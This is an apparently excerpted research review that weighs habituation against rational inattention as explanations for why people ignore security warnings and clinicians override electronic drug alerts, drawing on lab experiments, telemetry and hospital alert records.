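Researchers led by Bonnie Anderson and Anthony Vance found that people pay more attention to security warnings whose appearance keeps changing, and that the benefit lasted throughout a three-week experiment. This is some of the evidence hardest to reconcile with the theory that people choose what to pay attention to. If people skip warnings because reading them isn't worth the effort, a new colour or layout shouldn't make them more careful for long.

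Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues began with brain scans. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they measured how the brain's visual areas responded to repeated warnings. The response dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, report that the group found a larger decline for warnings than for images of ordinary software. Tiredness alone would not explain this difference, because it would have affected responses to both.

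### A week in the scanner

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 260 images of warnings and other software for three seconds each, and rated how severe each warning was. Forty of the warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of these always looked the same, while the other twenty changed each time, appearing with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or growing larger. The researchers call the changing warnings polymorphic. They had chosen these four variations from twelve tested in an earlier study of 25 people because they held attention best.

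On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points each time they viewed a warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen 19%, to 7.35. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Overnight, participants regained about 0.37, roughly half of the day's loss, and the recovery was no stronger for changing warnings than for unchanging ones.

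These results fit habituation in three rows of the table of rival predictions (repetition, rest and cosmetic change), but a person who used their attention perfectly could also have produced all three. The participants had little reason to keep reading. By the end of the week they had seen each unchanging warning 20 times, and they received $60 for taking part. Someone who remembers a text gains nothing by reading it again. They may need another look the next morning if they have forgotten some of it, or to check whether the wording has changed when a warning looks different.

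### Three weeks of app permissions

The same paper describes a second experiment, in which the content of the warnings did matter. Students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions. Permissions varied from app to app, so students had to read each warning to know whether the app was acceptable.

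The researchers showed 55 students a warning that always looked the same and 47 others a warning whose look changed at random each time. They introduced a new set of variations every four days. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students who saw the unchanging warning and 76% among those who saw the changing one.

About 37% of the 7,248 warnings in this experiment listed a risky permission, so rarity can't explain why students stopped reading the warnings. But none of the risky apps did any harm. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that this may have taught students to distrust the warnings. They reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, so learned distrust can't explain why one group stayed more careful. This is a good answer, although the comparison leaves out 32 of the original 134 students, who took part for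 no more than a week. The comparison would be misleading if careless students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other.

In the experiment, the odds that a student rejected a risky app were also about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more. This evidence is weak, since the result would narrowly miss significance in a conventional two-sided test. If the effect is real, it favours habituation or fatigue, because the break gave students no new information about the apps.

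### Should a new look matter to someone who chooses?

A student might reasonably have read a warning more carefully if it had a red background or an exclamation mark, since these usually indicate danger. But the warnings' appearance changed at random, and each student saw about 70 of them over the three weeks, which should have been enough for many to learn that the colour meant nothing.

A new look can also make it harder to skip the text. Suppose someone can dismiss a familiar prompt in one second but needs four seconds to read it, so reading takes three extra seconds. If they need two seconds to find the button in an unfamiliar layout, and reading still takes four, reading takes only two extra seconds. With a possible loss of 50 minutes, reading then becomes worthwhile at a prevalence of 0.067% instead of 0.1%. An experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) is consistent with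 this. As Vance and colleagues summarise it, users ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions.

However, this explanation probably accounts for little of the difference between the two groups of students. With 37% of the apps risky, spending three extra seconds reading is worthwhile for anyone who expects to lose more than about eight seconds by accepting a risky app. If reading takes only two extra seconds, that threshold falls to about five seconds. The new layout would therefore change the decision only for students who expect to lose between about five and eight seconds.

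It seems more likely that much of the decline was automatic. Rejections fell by 32 percentage points with the unchanging warning and by 11 with the changing one, so changing the look prevented about two thirds of the decline. Rational inattention can explain the remaining third, but so can learned distrust or habituation to the changes themselves. Telling half the students in advance that the colours and layouts were random would have helped settle this.

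For a company that issues warnings, the cause may matter less than how long the benefit lasts. The experiment's three weeks were much longer than a laboratory session but short compared with the time people use a phone or a programming tool. By the end, students who saw the changing warning were still accepting 24% of the risky apps.

### Warnings that look like everything else

Android users received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day, according to an analysis cited by Vance and colleagues. Most notifications aren't warnings, but software companies encourage developers to give all their messages a consistent look. People who have learned to dismiss ordinary messages may therefore dismiss a security warning the first time they see it.

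Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon. After each answer, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". A security warning replaced this box after either the first or the fifteenth picture. Participants believed they were browsing real websites and that the warning came from one of them. The table shows the share who clicked through each warning, calculated from the paper's reported odds.

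| Warning | Resembled the score box? | Clicked through after 1 picture | Clicked through after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

The score boxes made people more likely to accept the two warnings that resembled them, but not the other two. To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw the duck after 15 pictures didn't respond significantly faster than those who saw it after one, so fatigue probably didn't cause the higher acceptance.

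The experiment is less conclusive about appearance, because the four warnings also concerned different actions. Perhaps people are more wary of saving a program than of sharing their location. Only 3% clicked through the program warning at first, so that rate had little room to fall. About 60 people saw each warning at each point, too few to detect a small rise. The result for the browser extension was barely significant even in a one-sided test.

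This result bears on the table's row about having fewer other alerts, but in reverse, because participants received more messages. Habituation explains it if the response to one box spreads to similar boxes. Rational inattention can explain it too. Participants were under time pressure, and fourteen boxes in a row had contained nothing worth reading, so they could sensibly assume that the next similar box would be the same. The assumption was wrong, but they could have learned that only by reading the box.

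A follow-up by the same group, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), may be harder to explain as rational inattention. It reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, and finds that making warnings look different or respond to a different kind of action reduces the problem. Vance and colleagues argue that habituation can spread from notifications to warnings even when a person can consciously tell them apart. If so, this is difficult to reconcile with rational inattention, because someone who can tell them apart without effort should be able to ignore the notifications and still read the warnings.

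Consent dialogs may have the same problem. In a 2010 field experiment on them, *Trained to Accept?*, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell observed that automatic acceptance seems to spread from licence agreements to more important questions about privacy and online safety. Vance and colleagues note that they did not test this spread directly. The observation belongs in the row on cosmetic change, since people may accept a request that looks like a licence agreement without reading it, even if it asks for something quite different.

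Accepting a licence agreement unread is easy to justify because the text is long and people who want the software will nearly always accept it anyway. Korka and colleagues cite a survey in which 74% of respondents skipped reading privacy policies and 97% agreed to them.

People also repeat an old answer in a new situation when the stakes have changed. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants remembered how they had responded to a certificate warning on a library website and gave the same response on a banking website. Rational inattention predicts that someone with more to lose will look again, so this result counts against it in the row on stakes. The evidence would be weaker if participants felt that, in a laboratory, they had nothing to lose on either website.

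### Making people read

In two online experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured how well people notice changes to a familiar message. In the first (2013), participants dismissed a dialog many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Vance and colleagues report that only 14% recognised the change immediately. In the second (2014), the dialog appeared at one of four frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share who noticed the change at once to about a third.

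These results are relevant to the row about repetition. They fit habituation well, but participants had also seen earlier copies of the dialog and so had good reason to expect the same text again. The experiments therefore show that repetition is dangerous without showing how much of the inattention is automatic.

One remedy is to make people do something with the important text before they can continue, such as moving the pointer across it or typing part of it. Korka and colleagues include interactive designs that draw attention to the relevant evidence in their list of measures that have worked for security warnings. Rational inattention can explain why such designs would work, since reading a short line takes no extra time when the dialog is already holding someone up for five seconds.

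But everyone has to wait, including people whose prompts are harmless. In the earlier stream of 10,000 prompts with ten dangers, a five-second delay on every prompt adds almost 14 hours of waiting. If it raises the detection rate from zero to 80%, that is about an hour and three quarters for each danger stopped. If a ranking system can find 500 prompts that contain half the dangers, delaying only those adds 42 minutes, or about ten minutes for each of the four dangers stopped, so forced reading is much easier to justify for a few high-risk prompts. Delaying fewer prompts would also give people less practice at completing the required action without thinking about it.

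Another way to make people read is to hold them responsible for their answers. Korka and colleagues report that telling users a human auditor would check their security decisions also improved behaviour. This evidence supports rational inattention in the row on stakes, because an audit gives people more to lose by being careless. It would show that people read more carefully, however, only if dangerous approvals fell without a large rise in needless refusals.

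### What click-through rates can show

Early laboratory studies gave security warnings a bad reputation. In one study cited by Korka and colleagues, 53% of participants ignored warnings on an online banking site and entered their passwords. Krol and colleagues (2012) found that 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. More than half of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Both habituation and rational inattention would lead people to give that explanation, and people may not know why they clicked.

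*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined whether warnings were as ineffective in ordinary use as these studies suggested. It used telemetry, the automatic reports that browsers send to their makers, to observe more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

Telemetry records what people clicked but not how carefully they read. Suppose one browser shows 1,000 warnings and another, which filters out most false alarms, shows 100. Ten warnings in each browser are real. If users of both browsers stop at eight of the ten real warnings and continue past every false alarm, their click-through rates are 99.2% and 92%. The second browser's users look more cautious, but both groups are equally good at spotting danger. Without knowing which warnings were real, we can't tell whether a difference in click-through rates between browsers, or between types of warning, comes from the users,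 the design or the number of false alarms. Click-through rates alone therefore don't fill any row of the table.

Rates from 2013 are also dated, because they describe the browsers and websites of that time. Designers later found ways to lower them without persuading anyone to read the warnings. Korka and colleagues describe a redesigned warning that made the safe choice more attractive and hid the unsafe one behind an "advanced" button. A user who can't easily find the way to continue may turn back without understanding the danger. This design protects people when the danger is real, but it also stops more of them from reaching harmless sites.

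### Choosing with known odds

Herley argued that users are right to reject most security advice, but he had no data on whether the users who reject it are the ones with little to gain. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested this with a simulated bank account. They recruited 150 online workers, who could keep up to $5 if they logged in daily for five days. They told each participant how likely an attack was to empty the account, and offered two-factor authentication as extra protection. Participants who accepted had to enter a code from a text message at every login. Everyone knew the attacks were simulated, but they could really lose the money.

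Redmiles and colleagues considered protection worthwhile if the expected saving exceeded the value of the time it took. They valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour, based on survey data about similar workers. The next table shows the expected saving and the share of participants who made the better choice. A second round, with newly assigned risks, took place five days after the first.

| Chance of attack | Attacks prevented | Expected saving | Equivalent time | Better choice, round 1 | Better choice, round 2 |
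|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2.5 cents | 18 seconds | 33% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 50 cents | 6 minutes | 48% | 58% |
| 50% | 90% | $2.25 | 27 minutes | 63% | 75% |

Overall, 48% of participants made the better choice in the first round and 58% in the second. Redmiles and colleagues describe people as boundedly rational, meaning that they respond to risks and costs but don't always choose best. But there were only two options, so the first-round result is no better than choosing at random. Even in the second round, 107 people choosing at random would land at least eight points from 50% about one time in ten.

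The results at different risk levels are more informative. Protection was never worthwhile at the lowest risk and always worthwhile at the highest, so the table also shows how many people chose it at those levels. In the second round, 54% chose it at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest, which is the direction rational inattention predicts in the row where danger becomes more common and people know it. In the first round, however, the figures were 67% and 63%. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statistical model of that round, in which a higher risk made people more likely to choose protection. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the middle risk level, one of which is the 58% and 69% in its introduction.

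The calculation may also underestimate the benefit of protection. It counts the risk of attack once, although the researchers describe running the simulated attacks every evening. Some people they classified as too cautious may therefore have been sensible.

Many participants repeated their earlier decision. People who chose protection in the first round had about 83 times the odds of choosing it in the second, even though their risk could be very different. Repeating a decision is easy to defend at the lowest risk, where a better one was worth only 18 seconds of thought, but at the highest risk it could waste the equivalent of 27 minutes.

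The odds of choosing protection were more than twice as high for people who began with $5 as for those who began with $1 and earned the rest. Redmiles and colleagues attribute this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one has it. But an attack on the first evening would cost each person in the first group $5 and each person in the second only $1. The difference may therefore reflect larger stakes, which would support rational inattention.

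Redmiles and colleagues also estimate what would happen if a website for online workers introduced this protection. They assume that a quarter of workers have a 20% yearly risk of attack and the rest have a 1% risk. Making everyone use it would waste the equivalent of $126 a week per 1,000 workers. If only those who benefit used it, the gain would be $96. The researchers acknowledge that the risks are invented, but the example shows why general advice can be wasteful even when it is valuable to some people.

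Christin and colleagues (2011) paid people to run an unknown program on their computers. According to Redmiles and colleagues, 43% were willing to do so for $1. For a participant who expected an infected computer to take $200 worth of time and money to repair, running the program for $1 would be worthwhile only if they put the chance of infection below 0.5%. Some participants may have believed the risk was that low, while others may not have thought about it at all.

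Paying people to run a program makes refusing cost them more, and rational inattention predicts that they will then approve more readily. This is similar to the row on stakes, except that here the payment rewards carelessness. People's willingness to run a program for $1 doesn't by itself distinguish between the explanations, because people who had read every detail might also accept more risk for more money. To find out whether payment reduces attention, an experimenter would have to include some visibly dangerous programs and measure whether people still noticed them.

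### When nothing bad happens

In most of these studies, people saw warnings repeatedly, but *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes people who became less careful without seeing any. The 19 interviewees were North Koreans living in China without legal status, who could be arrested and forcibly returned if a phone call was traced. Many at first avoided posting photos or accepting contact requests from strangers.

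Nine participants had been in China for at least three years. Two had relaxed after learning more about digital security, and had replaced their general fear with more specific precautions. Six had relaxed because nothing bad had happened, although they understood the dangers no better. One participant said, "I just got less scared as time went on." The ninth remained highly vigilant but found it exhausting.

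Meng and colleagues call the first pattern adaptive habituation and the second erosive habituation. Neither is habituation in the narrow sense, because no stimulus was repeated. The erosive kind is closer to learned distrust, since people came to doubt that their precautions were necessary. The study had no warnings for people to ignore, so it doesn't fill any row of the table. It also relied on a few participants' accounts of their own past, so it can't show how common each pattern is.

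The distinction is still useful, because it can be reasonable to relax when nothing bad happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that their precautions are needed, and that if they are, dropping them would create a 2% chance of trouble each month. After three years without precautions or trouble, they should lower that 50% to about 33%. But if they would hear about only one in ten incidents, they should lower it only to 48%. If they kept up their precautions throughout, the lack of trouble is almost no evidence of what would happen without them.

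Meng and colleagues point out that harm can come long after the act that made it possible, for example when police search a phone that still holds old records. People can therefore become less careful without good evidence that the danger is small.

*Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) reviews research on how people learn from warnings and suggests that adding feedback to warnings may help people rely on them to the right degree. For instance, a browser could later tell users whether a site they visited despite a warning turned out to be malicious. Users who heard only about harmless sites would sensibly become less careful, so the feedback would have to include dangers other people encountered.

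## Clinical records of alert overrides

Doctors rarely get such feedback. A doctor who overrides a drug alert may not see the patient again, and harm from a drug can look like a symptom of the illness. But hospitals record alerts and how clinicians respond to them, and researchers have used these records to study overrides for more than twenty years.

### How often clinicians override alerts

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study. Override rates in newer systems are similar. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, gives a range of 46% to 96%. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts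 Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 alerts (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

Much of this variation probably comes from which alerts a hospital shows. The primary-care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. In the pilot trial in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, alerts appeared only when an order for an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) went against clear consensus recommendations. Prescribers changed 34% of those orders.

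According to Ancker and colleagues, van der Sijs and colleagues found that, across studies, override rates were no higher where clinicians received more alerts. Higher rates would be expected there if the number of alerts drove overrides. But hospitals also differ in their patients and software, so this comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if one hospital cut its alerts.

### Which overrides were justified?

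To find out whether clinicians were right to override alerts, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patients' charts afterwards and judge each override by rules set in advance. These judgments are the best available evidence of which alerts concerned a real danger.

Nanji and colleagues did this for hospital inpatients (2018) and, earlier, for outpatients (2014). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports the results from which the next table is calculated. The last column is an upper limit on the detection rate, calculated by assuming that every accepted alert mattered.

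| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged justified | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts | Detection rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients: allergy | 82% | 97% | 3 | 86% |
| Inpatients: duplicate drug | 52% | 98% | 1 | 98% |
| Inpatients: drug interaction | 68% | 62% | 26 | 55% |
| Outpatients: allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 | 78% |
| Outpatients: duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 | 93% |
| Outpatients: drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 | 43% |
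| Outpatients: kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 | 24% |

Clinicians overrode outpatient allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although the experts considered 92% of the allergy overrides justified and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians who divided their attention well would have overridden far fewer kidney alerts, unless those alerts were much less serious or took much longer to read. This appears to be evidence against rational inattention with correct beliefs.

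In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues argued that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation for the overrides in the outpatient study if clinicians had overridden every type of alert equally often. Since they hadn't, the clinicians may instead have underestimated how relevant the interaction alerts were. Showing the severity of an interaction more clearly might then help more than making the alerts more specific.

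The experts may also have been too strict. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers outpatient interaction alerts from the same years, 2009 to 2011, with the same override rate of 60%. Its reviewers considered 68% of the overrides justified, compared with 12% in the table, even though they examined only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Their figure would raise the upper limit on the detection rate from 43% to 68%. Reviewers within a team usually agree closely, but that only shows that they apply the same rules in the same way.

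In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care, reviewers counted an override of a drug-interaction alert as unjustified if it put the patient at risk of the associated harm, however rare that harm was. Most of the interactions could disturb the heart's rhythm. Under this rule, an override would be unjustified even if the doctor accepted a one-in-10,000 risk to give a necessary drug to a patient already on a heart monitor.

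All 15 interaction overrides in that study failed it. They seem to be the source of the lowest figure in the 2020 review, where the share of justified interaction overrides ranges from 0% to 95%. But the sample was unusual, because the researchers examined only overrides for which the doctor had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning", which accounted for just 1% of 26,501 overrides.

The same study shows how one doctor's reasonable choice can burden others. Reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 allergy overrides, most often because the patient had since taken the drug without a reaction. Yet clinicians corrected only one of the 48 allergy records. Correcting a record takes a doctor's time, and much of the benefit goes to colleagues who would otherwise see the same alert. The hospital's previous software had made corrections easier by offering to delete the allergy when a doctor overrode an alert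 because the patient didn't have that allergy.

Expert judgments of whether an override was justified do seem to be related to harm. In another intensive-care study in the 2020 review, Wong and colleagues found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 unjustified overrides and 2.7 per 100 justified ones. The gap may be somewhat inflated, since reviewers can see in the chart what happened to the patient and may judge an override more harshly if harm followed. Justified overrides can still account for many of the adverse events. If four in five overrides are justified, these rates imply that about 40% of the events follow justified ones.

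Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* judged 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may well be higher. Even 7.3% is over 70 times the prevalence in the invented stream of permission prompts. If reading an alert takes ten seconds and reveals any danger there is, it is worthwhile for a doctor who would spend at least 2.3 minutes to avoid missing a danger. Most doctors would surely spend more than that to avoid injuring a patient. If they still dismiss nearly every alert, they probably either think relevant alerts are much rarer or expect to know the alert's contents already.

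### A million and a half alerts in primary care

Ancker and colleagues studied how clinicians responded to alerts at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations, cancer screening and tests for diabetes, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The drug alerts warned of interactions and allergies during prescribing.

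The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested orders. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on four measures. A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30% lower for each increase of the size shown, after adjusting for other differences between clinicians.

| Increase | Reminders accepted, above median | Reminders accepted, below median | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
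|---|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) |
| Repeats up by five percentage points | 17.0% | 25.4% | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) |
| 100 more visits a year | 21.8% | 20.6% | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 22.7% | 19.8% | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) |

The first result is what we would expect if clinicians had a fixed amount of attention for each visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 60 per 100 visits. With four reminders, acceptance falls to 14%, or 56 per 100 visits. With two, it rises to about 29%, or 57 per 100 visits. The number accepted hardly changes, so additional reminders seem mainly to displace others.

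The same pattern would also appear if about 60 reminders in 100 visits were worth acting on and clinicians accepted all of them. Additional reminders would then lower the acceptance rate without causing clinicians to miss any useful ones. Ancker and colleagues had no expert judgments of individual alerts, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. A repeat usually contains little new information. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. This is easy to defend, because a clinician who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together doesn't need to decide again at every renewal unless the patient's condition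 has changed.

Clinicians who received many repeated reminders seem to have accepted fewer of their new reminders too. Acceptance fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, and ignoring repeats doesn't fully explain that drop. Clinicians still accepted at least 12% of repeated reminders, so replacing 5% of a clinician's reminders with repeats should lower overall acceptance by no more than about 3%. A rationally inattentive clinician might accept fewer new reminders if new and old ones look alike, because each reminder is then less likely to be worth reading. Habituation to similar-looking messages would have the same effect.

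Overriding reminders may also cause clinicians to receive more of them. A reminder about an overdue vaccination, for example, will probably appear again at the next visit if nobody acts on it. Clinicians who override more reminders would then receive more per visit, even if the number of reminders had no effect on how often they overrode them. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to receive more or fewer reminders in any of these comparisons, and adjusting for patients' illnesses doesn't solve this problem.

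Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted about as many reminders as the others. This fits an attention budget that resets with each visit better than one that covers the whole day. However, the workload measure was crude because it counted visits per year. A clinician with 2,000 visits in 200 days has the same daily load as one with 1,000 visits in 100 days. If clinicians differed mainly in how many days they worked, a daily budget could exist without producing a difference in acceptance between them.

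Clinicians who received one more drug alert per visit were nearly twice as likely to accept a reminder, the opposite of what we would expect if alerts compete for attention. Before adjustment, the ratio was only 1.17, and the data were compatible with no difference. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs, may be responsible. The result is also a weak test of competition because reminders usually came first, so a drug alert could divert attention from a reminder mainly if the clinician expected it or was still tired from the previous patient. Drug alerts also can't use much attention if clinicians dismiss them in a second.

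Clinicians seem to have dismissed the drug alerts. They accepted fewer than 1% of them, and the typical clinician's acceptance rate was 0.0% to one decimal place. This looks like the no-attention region, where small changes in the number or usefulness of alerts shouldn't affect behaviour. Acceptance was less clearly related to repeats and to patients' illnesses for drug alerts than for reminders. However, acceptance this close to zero has little room to fall, so the relationship could be weaker whatever the reason clinicians stopped reading the alerts.

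Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the difference remained after adjustment. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may be more likely to accept drug advice because they have less training in pharmacology. That fits the theory, since an alert is worth more to someone who is less likely to know its contents already.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder recommended flu vaccination for people over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Two others rose slowly and then declined, and three showed no clear pattern.

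If clinicians habituate to each reminder separately, their response rates to most of the six should have declined. But these clinicians were already receiving about 4,200 reminders a year in the same software, so they may have habituated to reminders in general long before the new ones arrived, and responded weakly to those from the first day. Rational inattention also predicts a flat response rate when people correctly guess at the outset how useful a reminder will be. Six reminders are too few to decide between these explanations.

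### Invitations to a clinical trial

One alert did become less effective over time. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, studied 178 physicians whose software alerted them when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the share of alerts they responded to fell from about 50% to 35%. The rate declined by 2.7% every two weeks and then levelled off, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. Ancker and colleagues describe the 2.7% decline as weekly, but a weekly decline of that size would have left the rate near 19%.

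Habituation to this particular alert, the kind that Ancker and colleagues failed to find, seems an unlikely cause because habituation is usually weaker when a stimulus is rare. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that the physicians received only 907 of these alerts in total, about five each, or one every seven weeks. They may, however, have been habituating to other alerts in the meantime.

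Physicians could more plausibly have learned that the alerts were becoming less useful. Health Data Management reports that referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, a much steeper drop than in responses. At first, about two thirds of responses led to a referral, and by the end only about a quarter did. Physicians may already have asked most of their suitable patients, in which case it was sensible to give the alerts less attention. Or they may have kept responding out of politeness while making less effort to recruit patients.

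Embi and Leonard couldn't tell whether repetition caused the decline in responses over the 36 weeks, even though the physicians they studied had been randomly assigned to receive the alerts. To separate repetition from other changes, some physicians would have to start receiving the alerts halfway through. If they responded as often as the others had at the start, repetition would be the likely cause. If they began at the lower rate the others had reached by then, something about the trial or the patients must have changed.

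Alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys show a similar pattern at a similarly slow pace. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 prescribers received more than 20 of these alerts each over three years and overrode 90.5% of them. Prescribers who received fewer overrode 70%. The 40 averaged about 50 alerts each, or fewer than two a month, so these alerts alone can hardly have overloaded them. Better knowledge of their patients' kidneys may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because reviewers found the most frequent overriders' decisions justified slightly less often than other prescribers'.

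A more recent recruitment trial was less successful. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports that in 2023 a hospital's software showed 216 clinicians 1,191 alerts asking them to enrol patients with heart failure in a trial. They enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients. On days when clinicians saw one of these alerts, they also received a median of 28 unrelated ones. This is consistent with alerts competing for attention, but the study had no comparison group with fewer alerts.

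Enrolled patients had usually triggered only two alerts before enrolling, whereas the median for all patients was 12 before the researchers changed the procedure and 6 afterwards. Repeated alerts therefore seem to have achieved little, although part of the gap exists because patients already in the trial need no further enrolment alerts.

### What the records leave out

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

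Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences. This would improve on override rates, because a doctor who learned to ignore only useless alerts would no longer count as fatigued. But it would miss doctors who ignored a new alert from the first day, because there would be no fall to measure. The response rate for drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' clinics was already so low that it could hardly have fallen further.

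The measure also doesn't show why a decline occurs. Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether declines coincide with overload, distrust or desensitization, which would require asking clinicians what they were thinking as well as recording their clicks.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Many said they could recognise an alert from its title, colour or layout and dismiss it at once, often without feeling fatigued. Some found such alerts useful as a quick nudge, even though the software would record only a fast override. A slow response could mean that the doctor was reading carefully or struggling to understand the alert.

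The interviews also suggest why annual visit counts may hide an effect of workload. Doctors said they were less attentive during ward rounds, late at night and when tasks had piled up. Pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages also competed with the alerts for their attention. In the theory's terms, λ varies within a single shift, and much of what changes it is missing from the patient's record.

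Personal stakes also affected how much attention doctors paid to alerts. One doctor was grateful for alerts about discharge medication because a mistake could be disastrous and "it is on you legally". Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention because each doctor could assume that a colleague would deal with them. Rational inattention predicts this effect of personal stakes, but habituation alone does not.

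Other accounts fit habituation or learned distrust at least as well. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, then gradually went back to clicking automatically once nothing had gone wrong for a while. Others picked up the habit from colleagues. A new doctor who sees everyone on the ward skip an alert may reasonably conclude that it is useless, even if none of them has read it for years, so the belief can persist without anyone checking it.

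Newton and colleagues didn't observe the doctors at work or examine their alert records, and people may describe their own inattention in a flattering way. A hospital could check these accounts by interrupting doctors after a few randomly chosen overrides and asking what the alert was about and whether they already knew the information. Doctors who had clicked without reading should fail to answer more often than those who had recognised a familiar alert.

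## Field trials that changed clinical alerts

Doctors may miss important alerts because unimportant ones use up their attention. A hospital can test this by switching off its least useful alerts and checking whether doctors respond better to the rest. For a fair comparison, the hospital must measure responses to the same alerts before and after, without changing their wording or appearance.

If doctors responded better to the remaining alerts after others were removed, that would fit both an attention budget and habituation to similar-looking messages. No improvement would count against habituation. It would also count against an attention budget if doctors had been spending significant time on the removed alerts.

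### How override rates fall by arithmetic

Hospitals often judge such a change by the overall override rate. Like a browser's click-through rate, this rate can fall even if everybody behaves as before. Here is an invented example.

| | Alerts | Accepted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor alerts | 800 | 16 | 98% |
| Serious alerts | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 56 | 94% |

If the hospital removes the minor alerts, its override rate drops from 94% to 80%. But doctors still override 160 of the 200 serious alerts, so patients are no safer.

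A single rule can have a large effect on the override rate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 very severe interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021. Prescribers overrode 88% of them. Nearly half the alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of anticoagulant. If prescribers overrode all of those, switching off that rule would have cut the override rate to about 76%, even if no one read the remaining alerts more carefully.

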